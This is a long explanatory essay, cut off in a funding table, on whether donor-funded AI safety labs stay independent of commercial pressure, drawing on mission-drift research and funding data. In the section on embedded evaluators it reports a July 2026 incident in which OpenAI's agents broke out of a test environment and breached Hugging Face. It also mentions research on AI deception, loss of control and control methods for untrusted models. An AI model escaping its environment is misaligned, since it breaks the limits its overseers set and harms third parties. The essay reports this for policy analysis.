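# Can philanthropically funded AI safety labs stay independent of commercial pressure over time?

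## What does independence mean for an AI safety lab, and what threatens it?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Researchers measure what AI models can do, look for signs that models deceive their developers, and design safeguards against losing control of them. Some work at universities or government institutes. Many work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for charities that depend on donations.

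Those charities have close ties to the industry they study. AI companies own the models and hire from the same small pool of researchers as the charities, and much of the next wave of donations will come from people who own AI shares. OpenAI began as a charity and now has investors. Every organisation needs somebody's money or goodwill, so a lab's independence is the degree to which it can keep deciding for itself what to study, what to say and what to turn down.

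### Three kinds of organisation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a safety nonprofit, meaning a charity that mainly researches or evaluates the risks of advanced AI. Its staff study AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Foundations, individual donors and pooled funds pay for nearly all of this work, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a little more. METR takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it does use a large free supply of tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models.

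OpenAI is a frontier lab founded as a charity in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit business in 2019. Since October 2025, that business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as board chair Bret Taylor explained in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley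 notes in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

Anthropic is a for-profit lab with a public mission and has never been a charity. In its 2021 incorporation papers, the company committed to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that she expects the real test of the mission to come if the public benefit ever becomes costly.

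### Four parts of independence

An independent lab can choose its research questions, publish what it finds and refuse work, all without risking its survival. An outsider can check each of these abilities, at least roughly, and a lab may be strong in one and weak in another.

One way to check whether a lab chooses its own research questions is to find out who proposed its recent projects. The form of its income matters because a donor who pays for a named project has already chosen the question, while an unrestricted grant leaves that choice to the lab. In *Why donate?*, METR tells supporters that gifts through its preferred donation site are unrestricted, and it credits independent funding with letting its researchers pursue the most promising directions.

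Freedom to publish depends on who can delay, edit or stop a report, and contracts usually settle that. Early in 2026 METR examined the risks from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had submitted certain earlier evaluations for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report. The researchers controlled the conclusions, although the companies could limit the evidence that readers saw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how any company could drop out silently before it cleared its private information for publication, and could remove that information from the text. METR mentioned such cuts only where its staff judged them highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

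A lab's freedom to refuse work is the hardest ability to observe, because refusals seldom leave a record. Its rules and client list give some indication. METR had accepted no payment from frontier labs for running evaluations when its head, Elizabeth Barnes, described its funding policy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, does paid work. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, as well as work for a British government department and an investment firm. Epoch may still have been free to refuse the frontier labs' contracts. That freedom would depend on how much of its income it would lose if those labs went elsewhere.

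A lab's ability to survive depends on how many months it could run without its largest supporter before it had to cut staff or close. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, would seem to do well on this test. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments of over $30 million for 2025, names five principal supporters, and argues that a varied funding base helps FAR.AI keep its research independent. But one of the five is the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier labs. Counting funders can also mislead, because five donors whose wealth depends on the same shares may all cut their giving in a crash. Supporters also include the companies that supply models for research. METR could replace one foundation with another, but nobody else could supply an unreleased model if the frontier lab that built it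 stopped sharing it.

A lab could pass all of these checks and still not be believed. METR's conflict-of-interest policy therefore includes a test of whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in an assessment if METR published the full details of a conflict. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) applies that test to METR and its peers. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The article documents financial and career ties but does not identify a finding that those ties altered, which limits it as evidence of bias. It is better evidence about trust, since the public has to judge evaluators by much the same outward signs.

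### Four channels of commercial pressure

Commercial pressure, meaning influence that starts with profit-seeking firms, can reach a lab in four ways.

- Money: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold charitable assets of roughly $370 billion on one estimate in The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), so a fall in the two companies' value would shrink the donations that safety nonprofits hope for.
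- People: METR has to compete directly with frontier labs for staff, according to Barnes.
- Access to models and computing power: companies often give outside evaluators limited access, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report.
- Ownership: the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, gains value as the company succeeds, so the charity in control grows richer when the business does.

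Sociologists call this mechanism resource dependence, meaning that those who control what an organisation needs gain power over its conduct. They don't have to make threats, because a researcher who hopes for a job, or for an invitation to test the next model, can work out alone which findings would be unwelcome.

Rules tend to cover some channels of commercial pressure better than others. In September 2026, the AI EvaluatorForum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on the terms for placing outside evaluators inside companies. Under these terms, frontier labs should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The letter therefore addresses ownership and direct payment specifically, but it covers careers and future access only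 through a general demand that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses pending job offers, that the standard cannot deal with the hope of future access, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented case that illustrates these problems, a man evaluates his sister's AI company with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company, and midway through the evaluation the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The case is exaggerated, but each tie in it is of a recognisable type.

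### What the nonprofit form protects

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule the legal scholar Henry Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint in 1980. Hansmann's explanation for why nonprofits exist starts with buyers who cannot judge the quality of a service. The provider might skimp and keep the money saved. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* argues that managers who cannot keep that money have less reason to skimp, so buyers can trust the organisation without inspecting its work.

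Hansmann himself acknowledged that nonprofits may still distribute earnings through "inflated salaries" and perquisites, in a passage that Holmen quotes in a review of nonprofit theory. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) questions how much Hansmann's theory explains, since most dental practices are for-profit although patients can hardly judge the work, and students can now learn a good deal about universities from rankings. It proposes that a shared purpose accounts for much of the success of nonprofits. Hansmann's explanation still seems to fit AI safety well, because nobody publishes a ranking of unreleased models and readers of a safety report cannot rerun the tests.

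The constraint covers only part of the problem. It stops managers from taking profits out of their own organisation, but it doesn't stop them from softening a report in the hope of getting a job at a frontier lab.

Charity law adds a second restraint, the charitable purpose. In the United States, a charity must devote its assets to the purposes in its founding documents. Its directors may not divert them for private gain, and if the charity closes, its remaining assets must still serve charitable ends. The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing these rules, and can investigate a charity and take its directors to court. Donors and members of the public usually cannot sue. OpenAI faced this kind of supervision when it changed its structure in 2025. Taylor writes that the company talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year and made several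 changes as a result. No equivalent official enforces a PBC's stated benefit. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

A charitable purpose restricts how a lab uses its assets more than it restricts the lab's judgement. A charity may sell services, hold shares in companies and accept corporate gifts so long as these serve its purpose, and a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity allows very different plans. A safety nonprofit could spend decades studying only questions its suppliers were comfortable with and still comply with the law.

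### The case for distance and the case for closeness

Independence matters to people outside these organisations partly because warnings must be credible to be useful. METR argues that AI could slip out of human control too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious, so the world needs early, evidence-based warnings, and independent institutions to analyse the evidence. A company that declares its own model safe has a product to sell, and if it declares the model dangerous, listeners may suspect it of advertising the model's power. Yet most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), so the people best placed to give a warning are often those whose warnings outsiders have most reason to discount.

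The other reason is that companies have little motive to pay for some work. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A firm that sells coding assistants would gain little from commissioning that study. Alexander Berger, head of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues more broadly in The Next Web's article that philanthropy can build guardrails sooner than government can, and says of the labs that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". His organisation funds such work and so has a stake in the conclusion, but his point about speed is hard to dispute.

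There is also a serious argument for working closely with the companies, starting with the access it gives evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model shortly before release misses some of the worst risks. A model may do harm while the company is still using it only internally, and much of the danger depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't see if they have access only to the model. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but other evidence supports the argument. For METR's 2026 risk report, the four companies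 gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, work that no one could have done from a distance.

Closeness to the companies also keeps research relevant. Barnes observes that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and an evaluator who has lost touch with current methods cannot judge them. The last benefit is influence. METR prototyped a scheme under which developers would strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities grew, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on it. Companies might have ignored the same proposal from a critic they refused to speak to.

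METR has been unusually frank that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of its 2026 exercise, including the silent exit, and how hard its staff resisted redactions. Staff sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the account suggests that they reversed any. The account shows that dependence on access alone can create pressure, even at an organisation that refuses the companies' money.

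The disagreement therefore depends largely on who can take the access away. If a company can end it at will, the closer evaluators get, the more the company can withhold from them. Contracts or laws that guaranteed access would let evaluators work closely with a company while giving up less of their freedom. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief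 executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier.

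## Why do organisations drift from their missions?

Mission drift is a lasting gap between what an organisation's founders set it up to do and what it does now. In most explanations from sociologists and economists, an organisation's purpose shifts as a side effect of sensible decisions to keep it going. People seldom decide outright to abandon a mission. The explanations differ over who makes the decisions that cause drift and why, so each suggests a different place to look for trouble at an AI safety nonprofit.

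### Leaders who protect the organisation

The sociologist Robert Michels gave an early explanation in *Political Parties* (1911), a study mainly of Germany's Social Democrats. Michels picked socialist parties because they believed in democracy and wanted to overturn the existing order. If even they grew cautious and fell under the control of a few leaders, other organisations probably would too.

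A socialist party with hundreds of thousands of members can't settle everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn to run newspapers, budgets and election campaigns, and soon know far more than the members, most of whom are glad to leave the work to them. The officials also come to depend on the party for their salaries and social standing. They could lose both if the party were banned, so they avoid bold moves that might advance socialism but risk a ban, and they can sincerely say that the cause needs a strong party. The party's survival, at first a means to socialism, becomes the aim. Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

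Michels went too far in calling the tendency towards oligarchy a law. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two internal parties competed and sitting leaders often lost elections. Michels's point about livelihoods applies to charities better than his point about voting, because most charities have no voting members, only a board that their leaders may have helped to choose. A charity director with fifty salaries to pay has much the same reason as a party official to put off a fight that could close the organisation.

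### Survival at the price of outside influence

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick traced drift to outside pressure. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor farming region. Private power companies fought it in court, and many local people distrusted a federal agency. The Authority's directors responded by working through local institutions. They handed much of the farm programme to the valley's agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers.

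Selznick called this cooptation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders who could threaten it into its own decision-making. The colleges and their allies defended the TVA politically, as it had wanted. But TVA staff who dealt with the colleges every day came to argue for the colleges' aims inside the agency. The TVA's mission changed without anyone voting to change it. The agency cut back its plan to keep a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public hands. It did little for tenant farmers and Black farmers, and it sided with the farm lobby against other New Deal agencies that might have been its allies.

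Selznick distinguished this informal sharing of real power from formal cooptation, in which outsiders get seats and duties but little say. An advisory council full of industry figures may therefore have less influence than a supplier with no seat whose objections the staff have learned to anticipate. In its account of its 2026 risk report, METR describes how the need for good relations with AI companies affected the design of the exercise, which fits the early steps of Selznick's sequence. Nothing in that account suggests the later steps, in which staff adopt a partner's aims on other matters.

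A study of one agency can't show how common the pattern is. The TVA's electricity programme survived, partly thanks to these allies, so a defender could call the farm policy a reasonable compromise. Selznick thought good leaders could resist such pressures, and in a later book he warned them about a "cult of efficiency", as Battilana (2018) recalls in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*.

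### Organisations that grow alike

An organisation can also change without any threat or bargain. When Walter Powell was a young academic, he used to see colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) that organisations conform too, becoming more alike once they form a recognisable field, even as each tries to improve.

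DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that make organisations resemble each other. Coercion comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a regulator that sets rules or a funder that wants reports in a certain form. Imitation comes from uncertainty, because managers who can't tell what works tend to copy an organisation that looks successful. Professional norms come from training and careers, because people who took the same degrees and move among the same employers share an idea of good work. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, DiMaggio and Powell argued that these pressures explain the resemblance better than the pursuit of efficiency does.

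The theory predicts that organisations will resemble each other most when they depend heavily on others, have vague goals, work with poorly understood technology and hire from one professional pool. AI safety meets all four conditions. A safety nonprofit can't easily prove that it has made a catastrophe less likely, so its staff may turn to achievements that frontier labs already respect, such as a high-profile benchmark or a paper at a machine-learning conference. Its research can then grow similar to the labs' research without anyone at a lab asking for it.

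Growing more like other organisations doesn't always harm a nonprofit. One that copies a lab's computer security has probably improved, and one that copies universities may pick up habits of open publication that protect its independence. The theory is more useful for predicting that a nonprofit will grow more like other organisations than for judging whether the change is good.

### Charities that start to sell

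*To Profit or Not to Profit* (1998), edited by the economist Burton Weisbrod, collects studies of American hospitals, universities, museums and other nonprofits that had turned to commercial activity. In Weisbrod's model, a nonprofit exists to provide something that buyers won't fully pay for, such as basic research or care for the poor. Its managers would rather not run a business, but they will sell other things to fund the mission, and they sell more when donations or government grants fall short.

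When a charity starts selling, it hires people with commercial skills, its managers spend more time on customers, and its staff have to justify work that brings in no money. Some donors notice the sales and conclude that the charity no longer needs their money, which makes it rely more on sales. But sales can also free a charity from a domineering donor. A charity that replaces donors with customers has to please different people, though it may depend on them about as much as it did on its donors.

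### Hybrid organisations

Some founders plan from the start to pursue a social mission while relying heavily on commercial revenue. Researchers call such organisations hybrids. In a 2012 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julie Battilana and three co-authors give the example of Hot Bread Kitchen, a New York bakery whose employees, mostly low-income immigrant women, learn job skills while they bake bread for sale. In a review of more than 3,500 applications for a social entrepreneurs' fellowship, almost half of the applicants in 2010 and 2011 had a mix of earned and donated income, up from 37 per cent in 2006. Many founders of hybrids hope that every sale will also serve the mission, so that managers never have to choose between mission and revenue.

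Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, seemed to come close to that ideal. In 1992 a Bolivian charity that couldn't keep up with demand for its loans spun off its lending into a commercial bank, Banco Solidario, or BancoSol. The bank needed expertise in both poor borrowers and finance, so it hired experienced staff from each field. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". The two groups came to resent each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate.

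Another Bolivian lender, Caja de Ahorro y Prestamo Los Andes, opened three years later and took a different approach. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience, trained them itself, and tied their pay to both the number and quality of their loans. This slowed its growth at first but proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a similar policy.

Battilana and Dorado, in *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (2010), compared two lenders in one country, BancoSol and Los Andes. They concluded that a hybrid needs a common identity that balances its two purposes, and that early hiring and training are crucial to creating one. They also found limits to how far hiring and training can reduce the tension between those purposes. Two lenders in one country are weak evidence for a general rule, especially as Los Andes could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. The conflict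 did not ruin BancoSol. Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, in *Banco Solidario S.A*, describe it as the top Latin American bank for very small businesses five years after a new chief executive took over in April 2000.

A lack of conflict can be a worse sign than conflict. Battilana and her co-authors warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that an organisation whose staff all come from one sector will have fewer fights but a much higher risk of drift, because people slip back into the habits of their previous work. A safety nonprofit that recruited only from frontier labs might have little internal conflict and still be at risk of drifting.

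Conflict can even help if people have a forum for settling it. French "work integration" enterprises hire the long-term unemployed, train them, and sell what they make. Social workers want the employees' time for coaching, while production supervisors want them working on the production line. Battilana reports that, in data from 2003 to 2007, enterprises that did well socially and financially gave the two jobs to separate groups but had them meet to argue over the trade-offs until they agreed.

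Boards also affect whether an organisation drifts. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguish two types of hybrid that boards need to supervise differently. In an integrated hybrid, such as a microfinance lender, the same activity earns revenue and serves the mission. These organisations usually drift by raising prices or serving richer customers, so the board has to check who is borrowing and whether the loans help them. In a differentiated hybrid, a business pays for separate social work. Managers may favour the business, so the board has to check that money and attention reach the social work.

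Ebrahim and colleagues also point out that hybrids answer to several parties at once. Investors and customers can withdraw their money, but the people the mission is meant to help usually have no such power. A safety nonprofit that tests models for a fee has this problem too, because the lab whose models it tests is paying for work that is supposed to benefit the public. OpenAI, where a charity controls a company with investors, has the same problem on a much larger scale.

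Measuring progress on a social mission can give it some protection when commercial goals are stronger. Battilana describes an IT outsourcing company in Cambodia that counted how many disadvantaged people it hired and how many went on to other jobs. It also appointed a full-time director for its social mission. At one point, board members realised from the figures that the company had missed its social goals, and they refocused on those goals.

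### What the microfinance data show

When the Mexican microfinance lender Banco Compartamos sold shares to the public, a handful of people made $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans, accused several lenders of drifting towards profit. Individual cases can't show whether microfinance lenders in general drifted, but average loan size is an unusually convenient measure. Very poor people borrow very small sums, so a lender whose average loan grows may have moved to richer customers.

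In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) found no evidence that the microfinance industry as a whole had drifted from its mission. They used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008, including 1,159 yearly observations of average loan size. The average loan did not grow over the period, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled. Group loans and rural lending, which tend to reach poorer people, became more common, although lenders' preference for women weakened.

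Mersland and Strøm's statistical analysis gives some support to both sides. Lenders with higher profits per customer made larger loans, as Yunus would expect, but so did lenders with higher costs per customer. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between lenders) in profit per customer increased loan size by an estimated 54 per cent or so, compared with about 85 per cent for cost. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the search for profit does push lenders towards richer customers, but that greater efficiency can cancel the effect. A wasteful lender might therefore drift towards richer customers even if nobody there cared about profit.

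The sample includes only lenders that agreed to be rated, mainly to attract funding, so it leaves out those that avoided inspection. Mersland and Strøm also acknowledge that lenders with small loans may have entered the data late, which could hide growth in loan size among the earlier ones. Average loans did not rise with a lender's age in the raw figures, but they did in one regression that controlled for other factors. Mersland and Strøm call for rigorous studies of nonprofits that became for-profit companies, the change most relevant to AI labs.

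Several earlier studies that Mersland and Strøm review also found no drift. Robert Cull and colleagues (2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries and found that lenders could pursue financial goals aggressively and still stay true to their missions. Fernando (2004) looked at 39 charities that had become regulated companies and judged that they had not drifted from their missions.

*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), by contrast, found signs of drift at lenders that were commercialising rapidly, with larger average loans as their mix of clients changed. It used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries. Because these data cover only one year, they are weaker evidence of change over time than Mersland and Strøm's, which typically cover each lender for four years. The two results are partly compatible, because fast commercialisation could cause drift at some lenders without changing the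 industry average.

Even loan size is an imperfect measure. Armendáriz and Szafarz treat average loan size as a reasonable first test of a lender that advertises itself as reducing poverty. But loans also grow when long-standing customers prosper and borrow more, or when a lender uses the profit on large loans to pay for small ones, and neither is a departure from the mission.

There is a little evidence that governance affects mission drift. In a student thesis on more than 600 lenders in 90 countries between 2010 and 2012, Rosales found that lenders whose boards had a committee on social performance made smaller loans and had more women borrowers. But lenders that already cared most about the poor may have been more likely to set up a committee, so the finding doesn't show that a new committee would change an indifferent lender.

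Researchers still disagree about mission drift in microfinance, where they can measure average loan size. AI safety has no equivalent measure, so both critics and defenders of a safety nonprofit will probably struggle to prove whether it has drifted.

### Drift or sound adaptation?

Some changes of direction are good decisions. The American charity that funded the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine turned to birth defects in 1958, once the vaccine had made the charity's original purpose much less urgent. Grimes (2019) calls it a "lazy and often false assumption" that new directions must damage an organisation.

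Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. When outsiders see such a gap, they judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changed world. An organisation can fail the second test by staying the same. The video rental chain Blockbuster made only minor changes as its customers moved online, and did not start an online DVD rental service until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

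Grimes and colleagues also predict that organisations with very little money or a great deal of it are more likely to change their core work than those with just enough. Those with very little have to follow whoever can supply more, while those with a great deal can indulge their leaders' pet projects. AOL's record share price, for example, allowed it to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Grimes and colleagues base this prediction on earlier research and do not test it. If they are right, a surge in donations from newly rich AI shareholders could cause a safety nonprofit to drift from its mission as easily as a shortage could.

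Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that this definition blurs drift with deliberate strategic change. Earlier work treated drift as slow, unintentional and often recognised only in retrospect. They add that many organisations have several missions, so one audience may see a change as faithful while another sees it as a betrayal. This could easily happen to a safety nonprofit that promises both to warn the public and to help labs build safer models. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues think having several missions also offers some protection, since groups with different values can stop any one set of interests from taking over.

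A definition that rests on perception has another drawback, which is that good publicity can make drift disappear. Grimes and colleagues themselves describe how organisations play down a change, justify it, or broaden their stated identity to cover it, as Tesla did when it dropped "Motors" from its name. A test that separates drift from adaptation should therefore use facts that an outsider could check:

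- Did the organisation record its decision and its reasons before the change? Drift seldom has a date.
- Would it have made the change if no funder, customer or supplier had stood to gain?
- Did it say in advance what result would show that the change served the mission, and did that result follow?
- Could it still go back, or has it lost the staff and income that it would need?

Suppose a safety nonprofit gives up public research to test unreleased models privately for frontier labs. This looks like adaptation rather than mission drift if the board wrote down beforehand that private tests would catch dangers earlier, then counted the dangers found and the fixes made, and kept enough other income to be able to end the contracts. Drift is more likely if the board signed the contracts first and justified them later. The same check applies to a lender that says its large loans support small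 ones, since its number of poor borrowers should rise if the claim is true.

The question about who stood to gain is the hardest to answer, because it depends on what the organisation would have done under different incentives. The best available evidence is how it behaved when similar reasoning favoured a less profitable choice. A written record of the decision proves little by itself, because a board can also document a deliberate decision to abandon its mission.

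### What each theory predicts for a safety nonprofit

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one organisation at the same time, but they would show up in different places.

| Explanation | Prediction for a safety nonprofit | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Michels | Leaders avoid disputes that could close the organisation | Public criticism softens as the payroll grows |
| Selznick | Staff adopt the views of a partner they need | Silence on policy questions that matter to that partner |
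| DiMaggio and Powell | Research comes to resemble that of frontier labs | The same benchmarks, formats and career paths |
| Weisbrod | Paid work crowds out research that nobody will buy | A growing share of staff time goes to customers |
| Battilana and Dorado | Staff without a shared identity split into camps or import old habits | Constant conflict, or none because all recruits come from labs |
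| Ebrahim and colleagues | The board attends to those who pay more than to the public | Board papers track income but not public benefit |
| Grimes and colleagues | Core work changes most when money is very scarce or very plentiful | A new direction soon after a lost grant or a windfall |

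## What does reliance on a few donors do, and how concentrated is AI safety funding?

The Tennessee Valley Authority made concessions to the farm colleges because it needed their political support. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik based resource dependence theory on this kind of need in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They thought the demands of outside suppliers often explain an organisation's conduct better than its managers' plans do.

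In their account, a supplier has more power the more important its resource is, the more freely it can decide who gets it, and the harder it would be to find elsewhere. A resource can be important even if it is a small expense. A laboratory may spend little on electricity, for example, but it can't work without it. A supplier's discretion depends largely on contracts. A funder that has signed a three-year unrestricted grant has given up most of its discretion until the grant is up for renewal.

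Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, shows how the three conditions can combine. In November 2025 it received $36,566,000 from Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until that month, and most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says its staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Few other funders could replace $35 million a year, which is more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's older funders, expects to give to all recipients in 2026.

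Redwood also has some bargaining power with funders. Coefficient writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Redwood specialises in methods for using AI models safely even if they can't be trusted, and a funder that wants this work has few other groups to fund. A large grant is also evidence only that a funder could apply pressure, not that it has.

### Counting donors

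Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A charity that gets 80 per cent of its income from one donor and 10 per cent from each of two others has an H of 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. With four equal donors, H is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and with a single donor it is 1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score, so the first charity's three donors are equivalent to about one and a half equal donors.

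H on its own assumes that the donors' fortunes have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that every donor's giving varies by the same percentage from year to year, and let ρ stand for the correlation between any two donors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in lockstep). The variance of the charity's income is then proportional to

H + ρ(1 − H)

If ρ is 1, the result is 1 however many donors there are. If ρ is 0.5, the charity with four equal donors scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.625, equivalent to 1.6 donors. That is only slightly better than the 80/10/10 charity's score with unrelated donors. Four people who all made their money from AI shares may therefore offer a safety nonprofit little more security than one.

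The index measures the risk of losing income, which is only part of independence. A nonprofit whose only donor owns no AI shares scores 1, the worst possible result. It may still be freer to criticise OpenAI than a nonprofit with five equal donors, which scores 0.2, if all five own OpenAI stock.

### Does spreading income help?

ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 earlier studies in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019). They found that nonprofits with more varied income were in better financial health, but the association was small. One likely reason it was small is that nonprofits must pay staff to win money from each new source and report on how it is spent.

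The result is only loosely relevant to AI safety. Studies of this kind usually count types of income, such as donations, fees and investments, rather than separate donors. On that measure, a nonprofit funded by ten unconnected foundations looks concentrated, while one that takes both a gift and a testing contract from the same frontier lab looks diversified. The studies also measure financial health, so they can't show whether varied income makes an organisation more willing to publish bad news.

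Concentrated funding can help a nonprofit grow. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), William Foster and Gail Fine looked at 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue, and found that most had done it by concentrating on one type of funding. Because they studied only nonprofits that had grown large, their sample would miss an organisation that relied on one source and lost it. Still, a safety nonprofit that insisted on ten small donors might stay independent but be too small to have much influence.

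### Choosing which organisations exist

A funder can change a field without asking its grantees to change their views. *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), by the sociologist Tim Bartley, shows how this happened with forest certification, which labels timber from well-managed forests. American foundations coordinated their grants to build certification into a new field, and brought in environmental groups that had started with different aims. Some of these groups kept protesting against companies that sold uncertified wood. The protests served the foundations' plan by giving companies a reason to join the scheme, so the foundations had no need to make the radical groups more moderate.

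Coefficient openly builds its field in a similar way. It sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and has published a list of projects it wants founders for. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also encourages existing grantees to bring it bigger plans. Even if every researcher at Resolution is free to publish anything, Coefficient will still have had a large influence on which questions researchers in the field study.

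Pressure of this kind is very hard to detect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient says it turns down many proposals, even good ones. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether Elmore is right about the motive.

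Other funders have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In October 2026 his fund withdrew a recommended grant from one researcher after reading public statements that it judged contrary to its values. No company stood to gain from that decision, but other applicants now know that their public statements can cost them funding.

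### Who paid for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform for small grants, keeps the most detailed public list of AI safety funders. The figures below, many of them estimates, were current on 1 November 2026 and leave out grants for other causes.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
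| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
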